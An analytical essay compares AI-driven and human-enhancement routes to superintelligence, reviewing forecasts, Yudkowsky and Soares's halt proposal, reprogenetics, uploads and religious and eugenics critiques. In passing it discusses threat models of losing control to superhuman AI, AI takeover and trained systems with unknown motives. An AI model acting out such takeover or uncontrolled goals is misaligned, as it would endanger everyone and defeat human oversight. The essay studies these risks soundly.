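Eden and colleagues expected that uploads might require us to radically revise our idea of a person. If a woman's brain were copied a thousand times, a court would need to decide which copies owned her house, whether any of them was still married, and how many could vote.

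## Which route could come first, and what would survive it

A child whose parents select the embryo in 2027 will reach adulthood in the mid-2040s. Forecasts for the machine route give much earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather use on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work much.

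The forecasters extended recent trends in several ways. One trend is in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The project's own model, using only runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
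| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on evidence from Anthropic. METR's report on that company was the biggest reason for the new dates. Mowshowitz found the report unsurprising, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck.

The forecast dates have also moved a lot within a year, and they could move back. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive of them then gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's figures imply. In January, one member of the project still expected AI that beats experts around 2035.

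A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave a later forecast, with even odds of fully automated AI research by early 2031 and a one-in-four chance by mid-2028. That estimate also predates METR's report. Even if full automation came as late as early 2031, the child from the 2027 embryo would be about three years old. The machine route has a lead of about twenty years, but neither event would be a singularity, because automated research could still level off and one clever child would not be a posthuman.

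### The proposal to enhance humans first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, want to remove that lead by halting the development of superhuman AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their book's central claim that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they explain how humanity might use the time that a halt would gain.

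Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment, the problem of making an AI want what its makers intend, is solvable but too hard for today's researchers, partly because they can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble when they tried to make gold, but chemistry could still develop despite their mistakes. The two men think a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, so researchers must succeed on the first try. People a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing, and might expect success only when they were going to succeed.

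Such people would need years or decades to do the work, so the AI companies would have to shut down first. "It's not a plan that can run alongside AI development," Yudkowsky and Soares write. They also don't expect enhanced humans to compete with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares that hope to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T, because such a horse is possible in principle but the car comes first.

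Their proposal therefore takes the first step of the posthuman route to make the machine route safe. The enhanced researchers would design a superintelligence rather than become one. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, which attacks the proposal, highlights a footnote in which the institute says it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the alternative of letting AI solve alignment. They argue that an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. But ordinary people couldn't fully check the work of enhanced researchers either. They would have better reason to trust the researchers' motives, which matters a lot, but even brilliant, well-meaning researchers could make mistakes.

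Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before turning to human enhancement, has since argued for a much larger effort on "reprogenetics", technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. In *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), he asked a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, to put more resources into it. He is aiming for gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, far beyond what embryo selection offers today.

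He assumes that anyone could use the technology, because restricting it would be unfair and impractical. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine it going to a "crack team" of supergeniuses in a carefully designed institution. He also wants the work to go ahead whether or not there is a halt.

### Twenty years of waiting

One reader of *New cause area* objected that an enhanced child born today won't be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen concedes much of this, writing in an *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AI capable of taking over the world arrives within 15 years. But he doesn't think anyone should be more than about 80 percent sure that it will.

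He supports this with a calculation. Suppose such an AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and that enhanced people will eventually make the world safe. If they manage this in 40 years instead of 50, they prevent disaster if the AI would have arrived in the decade between. The probability of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. For a yearly chance of 10 percent, he gets about 1 percent. The last two rows below extend his calculation to shorter forecasts, and the third column shows the chance that a child born now grows up before such an AI arrives.

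| Yearly chance of the AI arriving | Even odds within | No such AI for 18 years | Risk removed by finishing in 40 years, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% | 1% |
| 20% | just over 3 years | 2% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1 year | 0.0004% | practically none |

Lifland and colleagues' forecast is closer to the bottom of the table, where the benefit disappears, but few forecasters are as certain as those rows imply. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the AI will come within a few years, and would otherwise accept the 5 percent row, should still put the benefit at about 1 percent. The assumption that enhanced people would make the world safe is shakier. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large.

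Benson-Tilsen doubts the short forecasts for two main reasons. He thinks today's models got most of their ability by imitating human work, and that faster coding does little for the most important research, which depends on ideas. METR estimates that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which counts against the second reason, but it also found that models were poor at research judgment.

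Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an adult-enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without one he expects adult methods to take decades too. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the many people who already carry them, whereas an experiment on an adult brain might yield one result after a year. Animal experiments are little help, because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that applies to people. The adult brain has also lost much of the flexibility it had in childhood.

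### Whether a halt would hold

The halt would have to be very long. Gains of 30 to 50 points probably require laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, or editing many genes at once. If one of these methods became safe in 2035, the first people to benefit could not start work on alignment until around 2060.

Vinge would have expected the agreement to collapse well before that, because whoever breaks it benefits from every advance. Lifland and colleagues are less fatalistic and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. But they warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, so stopping only the leading companies might not stop the technology.

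*HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's collection of reasons his own proposal might backfire, distinguishes training large models from theoretical work on new kinds of AI. Training a leading model takes a large data center, and inspectors can look for its chips, power use and heat. Theoretical work takes only conversation and ordinary computers, so regulators would struggle to detect it or even define it. A halt might therefore stop large training runs while theory continued. Any idea that reduced the computing power needed for training would then let someone violating the halt use a smaller data center, which would be easier to hide.

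Enhanced people might supply those ideas. Benson-Tilsen notes that very clever people often like technical puzzles, and that AI research offers many of them and pays well. Extra intelligence would help most where a shortage of hard ideas limits progress. Regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, so enhancement could speed up AI research more than it speeds up the laws against it. Companies and governments might also rush to finish their AI work before a rival's enhanced children grew up. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe every argument on his list, but some of them give him pause.

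*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), his case in favor, uses a "reversal test". Anyone who thinks smarter people would make the world more dangerous should say whether less intelligent people would make it safer and, if not, explain why the present level is the best one. An opponent could reasonably answer yes, because with fewer brilliant AI researchers, the world might have had more time to prepare.

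The objection that smarter people would build the machine sooner, however, applies only if AI is slow to arrive or a halt holds for decades. If AI arrives in the next few years, today's embryos will be too young to have hastened it. A halt meant to give enhanced people time would have to stop them from building the machine.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, suggests that enhanced humans might make it easier to keep delaying superhuman AI. Many more very clever people could speed up medicine and other sciences, leaving less excuse to rush. Benson-Tilsen makes the same argument but doubts that the effect would be very large. That doubt seems right, because a company looking for cheap labor would still prefer workers it can copy.

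### Fang and talon

Even if enhanced humans came first, they might not be safer than machines. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would be, because humans come "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else, and the cleverest people alive today have ordinary social motives. But Yudkowsky and Soares would still start with visibly altruistic people and enhance them slowly, and they accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab.

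In 1993, Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer route. But a reader of his draft paper pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to see competition as deadly. He thought a mind designed from scratch might be much kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

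That comparison favors the machine only if its designers can choose its character. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that companies *grow* today's AI through training, without understanding the motives that result. A trained machine could turn out kinder than any human or far worse. The range of human character is better known, and it includes tyrants. An enhanced elite could do great harm without being unusually cruel, because ordinary greed would be dangerous in people whom nobody else could outwit.

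The open access that Benson-Tilsen proposes would make a small ruling elite less likely. It would also rule out choosing kind people, which Yudkowsky and Soares's plan partly depends on.

In the best future Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors and remember where they came from, which would soften any injustice. These successors would treat unenhanced people kindly and might even let them feel like the masters of godlike slaves. Vinge also recalled a rule he attributed to I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. The rule might appeal to enhanced people who expected a still cleverer generation to follow. But that generation wouldn't be obliged to follow their example, and Vinge admitted that most of his friends didn't believe the rule would work.

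### Pearce's argument from empathy

Pearce is equally pessimistic about human nature, but he wants to change it. He thinks unaltered humans with modern weapons are a greater threat than runaway AI, and points out that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. He discusses giving everyone more oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust, but warns that it can make people more hostile to outsiders and would leave them open to exploitation by anyone who went without it.

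His long-term answer is a stronger form of mirror-touch synesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. He argues that people who felt every injury as their own could not go around hurting others for no reason.

The standard objection is that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. Pearce replies that their knowledge is incomplete, because fully grasping another person's pain would mean feeling it. On this view cruelty is a kind of ignorance that a full-spectrum superintelligence wouldn't have. But this makes benevolence part of the definition of full-spectrum superintelligence, and gives no reason to think enhancement would produce such a mind. A biohacker could become much better at mathematics and persuasion without gaining any empathy, and might do better in a competitive world without it. Even someone who feels another person's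 pain may not help, because it may be easier to look away or to get rid of the person who is suffering.

Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence might not preserve humanity. Pearce says a superintelligence would show no special friendliness to humans, and he sees no clear reason why a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form. It might instead turn each of them into a "blissful smart angel", which anyone who wants to remain human would regard as a loss. Pearce also thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, since someone who cares intensely about suffering might conclude that life should end. He blames this on the limits of human understanding, but it fits awkwardly with his expectation that compassion will make the future safe.

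### Human values in copied minds

Koene hoped that emulation would preserve human values. A copied person would have human values from the start, without anyone having to write them down as rules. It is less certain that a trained AI or a heavily edited brain would have them.

The trouble comes later, as selection changes the emulations' values. In Hanson's economy, employers choose whom to copy, so a worker who insists on free evenings with the family gets fewer copies. After many rounds of copying, the population would still descend from humans but would have an unusual selection of human values. Emulations could also live through a thousand years of their own history in one calendar year, giving their values more time to change. Few people from the eleventh century would recognize modern values as their own, and that change happened among people with ordinary brains.

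### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden questions whether human origins would matter in the long run. In *The disconnection thesis* (2012), his chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, he discusses Vinge's singularity and asks what would make a being posthuman. His answer depends on "wide humanity", meaning people together with the technology and institutions they live among, rather than on an essence that humans have and posthumans lack.

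A "wide descendant" is anything this whole system produces, by birth or manufacture, such as an edited child, an emulation or a self-improving program. It becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave the system and act for purposes that humans didn't set. It would then be feral, like a farm animal that has escaped and no longer needs the farmer.

Roden's test for a posthuman is independence, whereas the word usually refers to ability. A person with an IQ of 230 who has a job and pays rent would not be posthuman in his sense, but a fairly stupid machine that repaired and copied itself without human help might be. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures* explains that posthumans might have no genetic link to humans, only a shared history of technology. Both routes to a singularity could therefore end in disconnection, even if they start from very different minds.

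Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, refers to "alteration" instead of enhancement because "enhancement" implies improvement. He considers the possibility that no common scale could rank posthuman values against human ones. Vinge had similarly thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds that exchange information slowly. Promises and punishments, for instance, make less sense for beings that can merge with one another or delete a memory.

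The thesis establishes only a possibility. Grown children can be independent of their parents and still care about them, and ordinary humans have often abandoned their ancestors' values without leaving wide humanity. But Roden is right that descent alone guarantees nothing. We can still reasonably expect a first generation of slightly cleverer people, with ordinary brains and ordinary childhoods, to have recognizably human values. That expectation weakens with every redesign, and an intelligence explosion of either kind would involve many redesigns in a short time. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to stop at a step or two beyond Einstein, although nobody knows how they would persuade the enhanced researchers to stop there too.

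## Who believes in a singularity, and the charge that it is a religion

In the 1990s, many of the people who now disagree about which route to superintelligence should come first were on the same mailing list. Its members included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Max More, a British philosopher who led the movement behind it. The writer Jules Evans, quoted in Roughly Daily's *To be what you want to be*, puts the membership at about 100.

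The movement's followers called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) visited some of them in Culver City, California, and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to escape the limits of biology. Their ambitions included intelligent machines, longer lives and uploaded minds, so they didn't have to choose between the machine and posthuman hypotheses.

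Humanity+ traces its history back through groups in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe to More's Extropy Institute. Bostrom and Pearce founded it in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism more respectable among academics.

The machine hypothesis got its own organization in 2000, when Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was 20 and wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he decided that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue disastrous goals. He still believed in an intelligence explosion, but the institute turned from trying to hasten superintelligence to warning about it.

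Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. It mostly sells short courses on new technology to executives and entrepreneurs, and is not a university in the usual sense. In 2012 it acquired the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the next year.

By then the summit had helped bring the machine hypothesis into business. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through it in 2010, and Thiel became an early backer of their company, DeepMind, which Google later bought. OpenAI and Anthropic followed, and automating AI research went from a topic on mailing lists to a company goal. The posthuman hypothesis became associated with companies that test embryos or build brain implants. Some of the same investors fund both kinds of work. Thiel's Founders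 Fund, for example, backs the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics.

### What researchers have said when asked

In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and the computer scientist Bart Selman led a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members talked for several months and then met at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. According to its interim report, which Eden and colleagues included in their collection, the panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

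The report gives hardly any reasons for this confidence. It mentions that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, but slow progress is weak evidence about what would happen if machines started doing the research. Some panelists, though, wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion and estimating its likelihood. The panel's shorter-term worries, including malicious software that learns about its targets and machines that seem to care about people, have held up better. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher who wrote a response for the collection, warned that simply dismissing the larger scenarios could be a historic mistake.

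Horvitz also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The co-authors need not think an explosion is likely, but some of the best-known people in the field are now working on a question that the panel had treated mostly as a matter of reassuring the public.

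In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed a larger group. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. The team asked some of them about an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29 percent thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent put the chances at about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. When the team repeated the question in 2023, slightly more than half put the chances at about even or better, barely more than in 2016, even though AI had improved greatly.

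Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, most often about a shortage of computing power. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

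Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognize such ideas in advance.

These numbers aren't a reliable measure of opinion among AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal connections, so people who had already thought about an intelligence explosion were more likely to take part. Their wording also differs from Grace's. They defined an intelligence explosion to participants as AI building better AI, faster each time, leading to "exponential growth" and eventually no need for humans. Exponential growth is steadier than runaway growth, so someone could accept most of that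 definition and still reject the idea of runaway growth.

The questions in both studies also covered only the machine hypothesis. Few AI researchers know much about embryos or brain tissue, so they would not be the right people to ask about the posthuman hypothesis.

### Immortality as software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that the hope of living on as software closely resembles older beliefs about the soul. In her chapter of the 2012 collection, she calls it "techno-supernaturalism" and finds it in Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. The twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides called the body only the carrier of the soul, and these writers similarly treat the body as replaceable hardware for a program. Maimonides promised a bliss that nobody on earth could comprehend, much as Bostrom describes posthuman feelings as beyond human imagination. Tipler expects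 vast future machines to resurrect everyone who has ever lived, as simulations.

Proudfoot asks how those machines would know whom to simulate, since the traces that a medieval peasant left behind are compatible with countless different lives. The machines would also need a reason to simulate anyone. Tipler thinks they would feel obliged to humans as their distant parents, but Proudfoot replies that they might feel no more obligation than people feel toward millipedes. A religious believer can answer both points by saying that God knows everything and loves people. Tipler needs to show that the machines would also know everything and love people, but he doesn't.

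Her main philosophical objection is that self-improvement conflicts with these writers' account of survival. They think a person is a pattern of information and survives as long as the pattern does, but posthumans are supposed to keep upgrading themselves, which changes the pattern. Tipler answers that the old and new patterns only have to be sufficiently close. Suppose an uploaded woman upgrades herself once a year, and each version is close enough to the last to count as the same person. Then version 1 is the same person as version 2, version 2 the same as version 3, and so on, which makes version 1 the same person as version 100. But version 100 may be nothing like version 1, in which case they are different people by Tipler's test.

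Proudfoot considers a solution that uses fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. It might be 99 percent true that the woman is the same person after one upgrade and almost completely false after a hundred. This removes the contradiction, but supporters would still have to explain what it means to be half the same person, and being only partly the same person falls well short of the immortality they promised.

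In his reply to her chapter, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen calls this "nitpicking". He says ordinary personal identity is just as vague, because nearly everything about him has changed since he was a child. He thinks continuity connects him to that child, because there was always a body and a personality distinct from the rest of the world. He therefore agrees with Proudfoot that a simulation made decades after someone's death would not be that person, but he thinks gradually replacing the body with electronics could preserve a person's identity. This seems the better view of upgrades, because the puzzle about version 100 applies equally to a toddler who grows into an old woman, and people still think the toddler has a future.

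Proudfoot also accuses Kurzweil of faith in a more literal sense. Kurzweil admits that a copy of his mind made while he was alive would not be him, even if someone then destroyed the original, but he still holds that a person is a pattern. Proudfoot says he believes this despite seeing that it is false. That is a little harsh, because people in every field keep theories with unsolved problems when they have nothing better. A fairer criticism is that Kurzweil has no answer to a serious objection.

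Proudfoot's criticism applies to one part of the posthuman hypothesis, the claim that people alive today could live forever by becoming software. It doesn't affect Good's argument, which doesn't involve an afterlife. Nor does it affect Hanson's economy of copied workers, since a copy can do a job whether or not it is the same person as the original.

### Faith without evidence

In the next chapter of the collection, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello attack the machine hypothesis instead. They compare the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, which are also important, unseen and distant in time. To judge what would justify believing in such an event, they use a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. At the midpoint, the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong. Above that, a claim can be probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or certain. They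 call a person a "fideist", someone who relies on faith, if that person believes a conclusion even though one of its premises ranks no higher than the midpoint.

They apply this test to Chalmers's three-step argument that AI will lead to superintelligence. They conclude that its supporters fail the test, and give three main reasons:

- Human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can, so human-level AI might be impossible.
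- Computers in 2012 were worse at conversation than a bright toddler and worse at programming than a mediocre beginner.
- Nobody had explained what a superhuman mind could do that a human mind can't, apart from working faster.

The first reason relies on a mere possibility. Doubt about AI needs some evidence, just as a jury needs more than the possibility of an unknown twin to acquit a defendant. The futurist Michael Anissimov replies that nothing in cognitive science suggests that brains exceed what computers can do. He regards the suggestion as another attempt to find something special about humans, like the earlier belief that they were separate from the animals.

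Vinge also wrote a reply, which addressed the second reason. Bringsjord and his colleagues had challenged computer scientists to build a machine that could turn a mathematical description of a simple function into a working program. Vinge answered "Tell me more!" because he thought the computers of 2012 could probably do it. Language models now do it routinely. By Bringsjord and his colleagues' own standard, the evidence for human-level AI is much stronger now than when they wrote.

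Vinge answered the third reason with a machine that could pass for a human in conversation but ran much faster. He had long called this weak superhumanity, and he thought it at least gave the discussion a definite goal. Bringsjord and his colleagues had already dismissed speed as trivial, but they were thinking of simple programs on faster chips. A speedup that fit a thousand years of human-level thought into one year would not be trivial.

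Vinge also replied more generally that nobody can prove forecasts about technology as mathematicians prove theorems, so planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Some people will act on faith, and he thought that was fine, because without a little of it entrepreneurs would fail less often but also invent less. His own practice was closer to forecasting than to faith. Unlike most believers in miracles, he had published signs that would show he should not expect a singularity, such as hardware that stopped improving.

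The test has another weakness, which is missing from both replies. Its most lenient version requires only that each premise be probable, but the chances of the steps multiply. If each of Chalmers's three steps has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, superintelligence has only a 34 percent chance. Someone could therefore pass the test and believe a conclusion that is probably false. It takes no faith, however, to put the chance of an explosion at 34 percent and prepare for it.

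The criticism still applies to people who are sure a singularity is coming, because the evidence for the last step, from AI slightly beyond humans to AI far beyond them, remains thin. Bringsjord and his colleagues also list past predictions, including Good's for 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction for 2021, and both dates passed without a singularity. Missed dates are common in religious movements that expect the end of the world, but also in ordinary forecasting, so the better test is whether forecasters change their methods when they miss.

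### Apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the broader set of beliefs "Apocalyptic AI". In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson trace it to Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Geraci says those texts express a sense that the present world is wrong, hope for a perfect new one, and the belief that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil fit this pattern well because they regard biology as a prison, expect intelligence to spread through the universe, and expect software to take the place of the purified body.

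Good and Yudkowsky fit the comparison with religion less well. Good wanted machines to solve practical problems, and Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop it. Ancient apocalypses also contain destruction, but in them God guarantees that the right side wins. Yudkowsky sees no such guarantee, which is why he wants to halt AI development.

Supporters differ over how much the comparison with religion bothers them. The Guardian's *God in the Machine* reports that most transhumanists are atheists, and that many, like Kurzweil, see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. But Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) starts with ceremonial burial and religious writings, as early evidence of a wish to overcome human limits. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, writes in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*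 (2011) that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views. Teilhard de Chardin would have agreed, and Tipler uses Teilhard's term "Omega Point" as a name for God.

### The link to eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes their argument that the effort to build human-level AI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people in that tradition are still widespread in the AI movement. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility.

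Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes how they divide eugenics into two waves. The first tried to change a population over generations by controlling who had children. The second relies on genetic technology and individual choice. Transhumanism does have a historical connection to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society a few years later.

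This history bears much more directly on the posthuman hypothesis, because embryo selection ranks possible children by their genes, while a self-improving program has none. The link to the machine hypothesis is a shared belief that intelligence can be measured on one scale and that more of it is better, but people can believe this without accepting eugenics. Good did connect the two, but he treated selective breeding only as a fallback in case the machine route failed.

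In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of the analysis, saying that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions common in Silicon Valley, such as the idea that human minds aren't unique. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But people can accept a few premises without accepting a whole ideology, and many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

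Torres has also called the bundle a secular religion that promises to build heaven in this world. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. This answers the suggestion that hope itself is suspicious, but not Proudfoot's complaint about specific promises of immortality and resurrection. Brennan makes a stronger point in saying that Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Whatever their views on Huxley, people who think AI could wipe out humanity in 30 years will worry about it more than people who don't.

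Gebru and Torres's claims about present harm don't depend on the history either. If a system treats disabled people unfairly, that is wrong even if its makers have never heard of eugenics and no singularity ever comes.

### Motives on both sides

Proudfoot draws on terror management theory, which holds that people adopt beliefs partly to cope with knowing they will die. There is some direct evidence of this motive. The Christian Century describes an open letter on the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth's website that asks for a right to have one's brain preserved at death or even earlier. More than 200 people had signed it, and one wrote, "I want to live forever." But Proudfoot adds in a footnote that such a motive does not make the singularity hypothesis false.

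Fear of death also explains belief in the machine hypothesis less well, since many of its best-known supporters expect an intelligence explosion to kill them. Money and status are more plausible motives. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues pointed out that AI companies gain from exaggerating, because they answer to investors, and that believers are more likely to join these companies. But academics have motives for skepticism too. One said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another described skepticism as part of academic culture. Participants with ties to China, Germany and Britain also reported more skepticism there than in Silicon Valley.

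If a belief varies this much with employer and country, many people on both sides must be relying partly on what their colleagues think. Company researchers can reply that they have seen the progress firsthand. That gives them an advantage in judging what current models can do, but nobody has yet seen what happens after AI takes over the research.

Motives deserve more attention when a claim is hard to check. If a company announces that AI has doubled its pace of research, competitors and outside testers can judge from its next few models whether the pace lasts. But a person who pays to have their brain preserved for uploading may wait centuries for a result, and if the method fails, they won't be alive to hold the provider to account.
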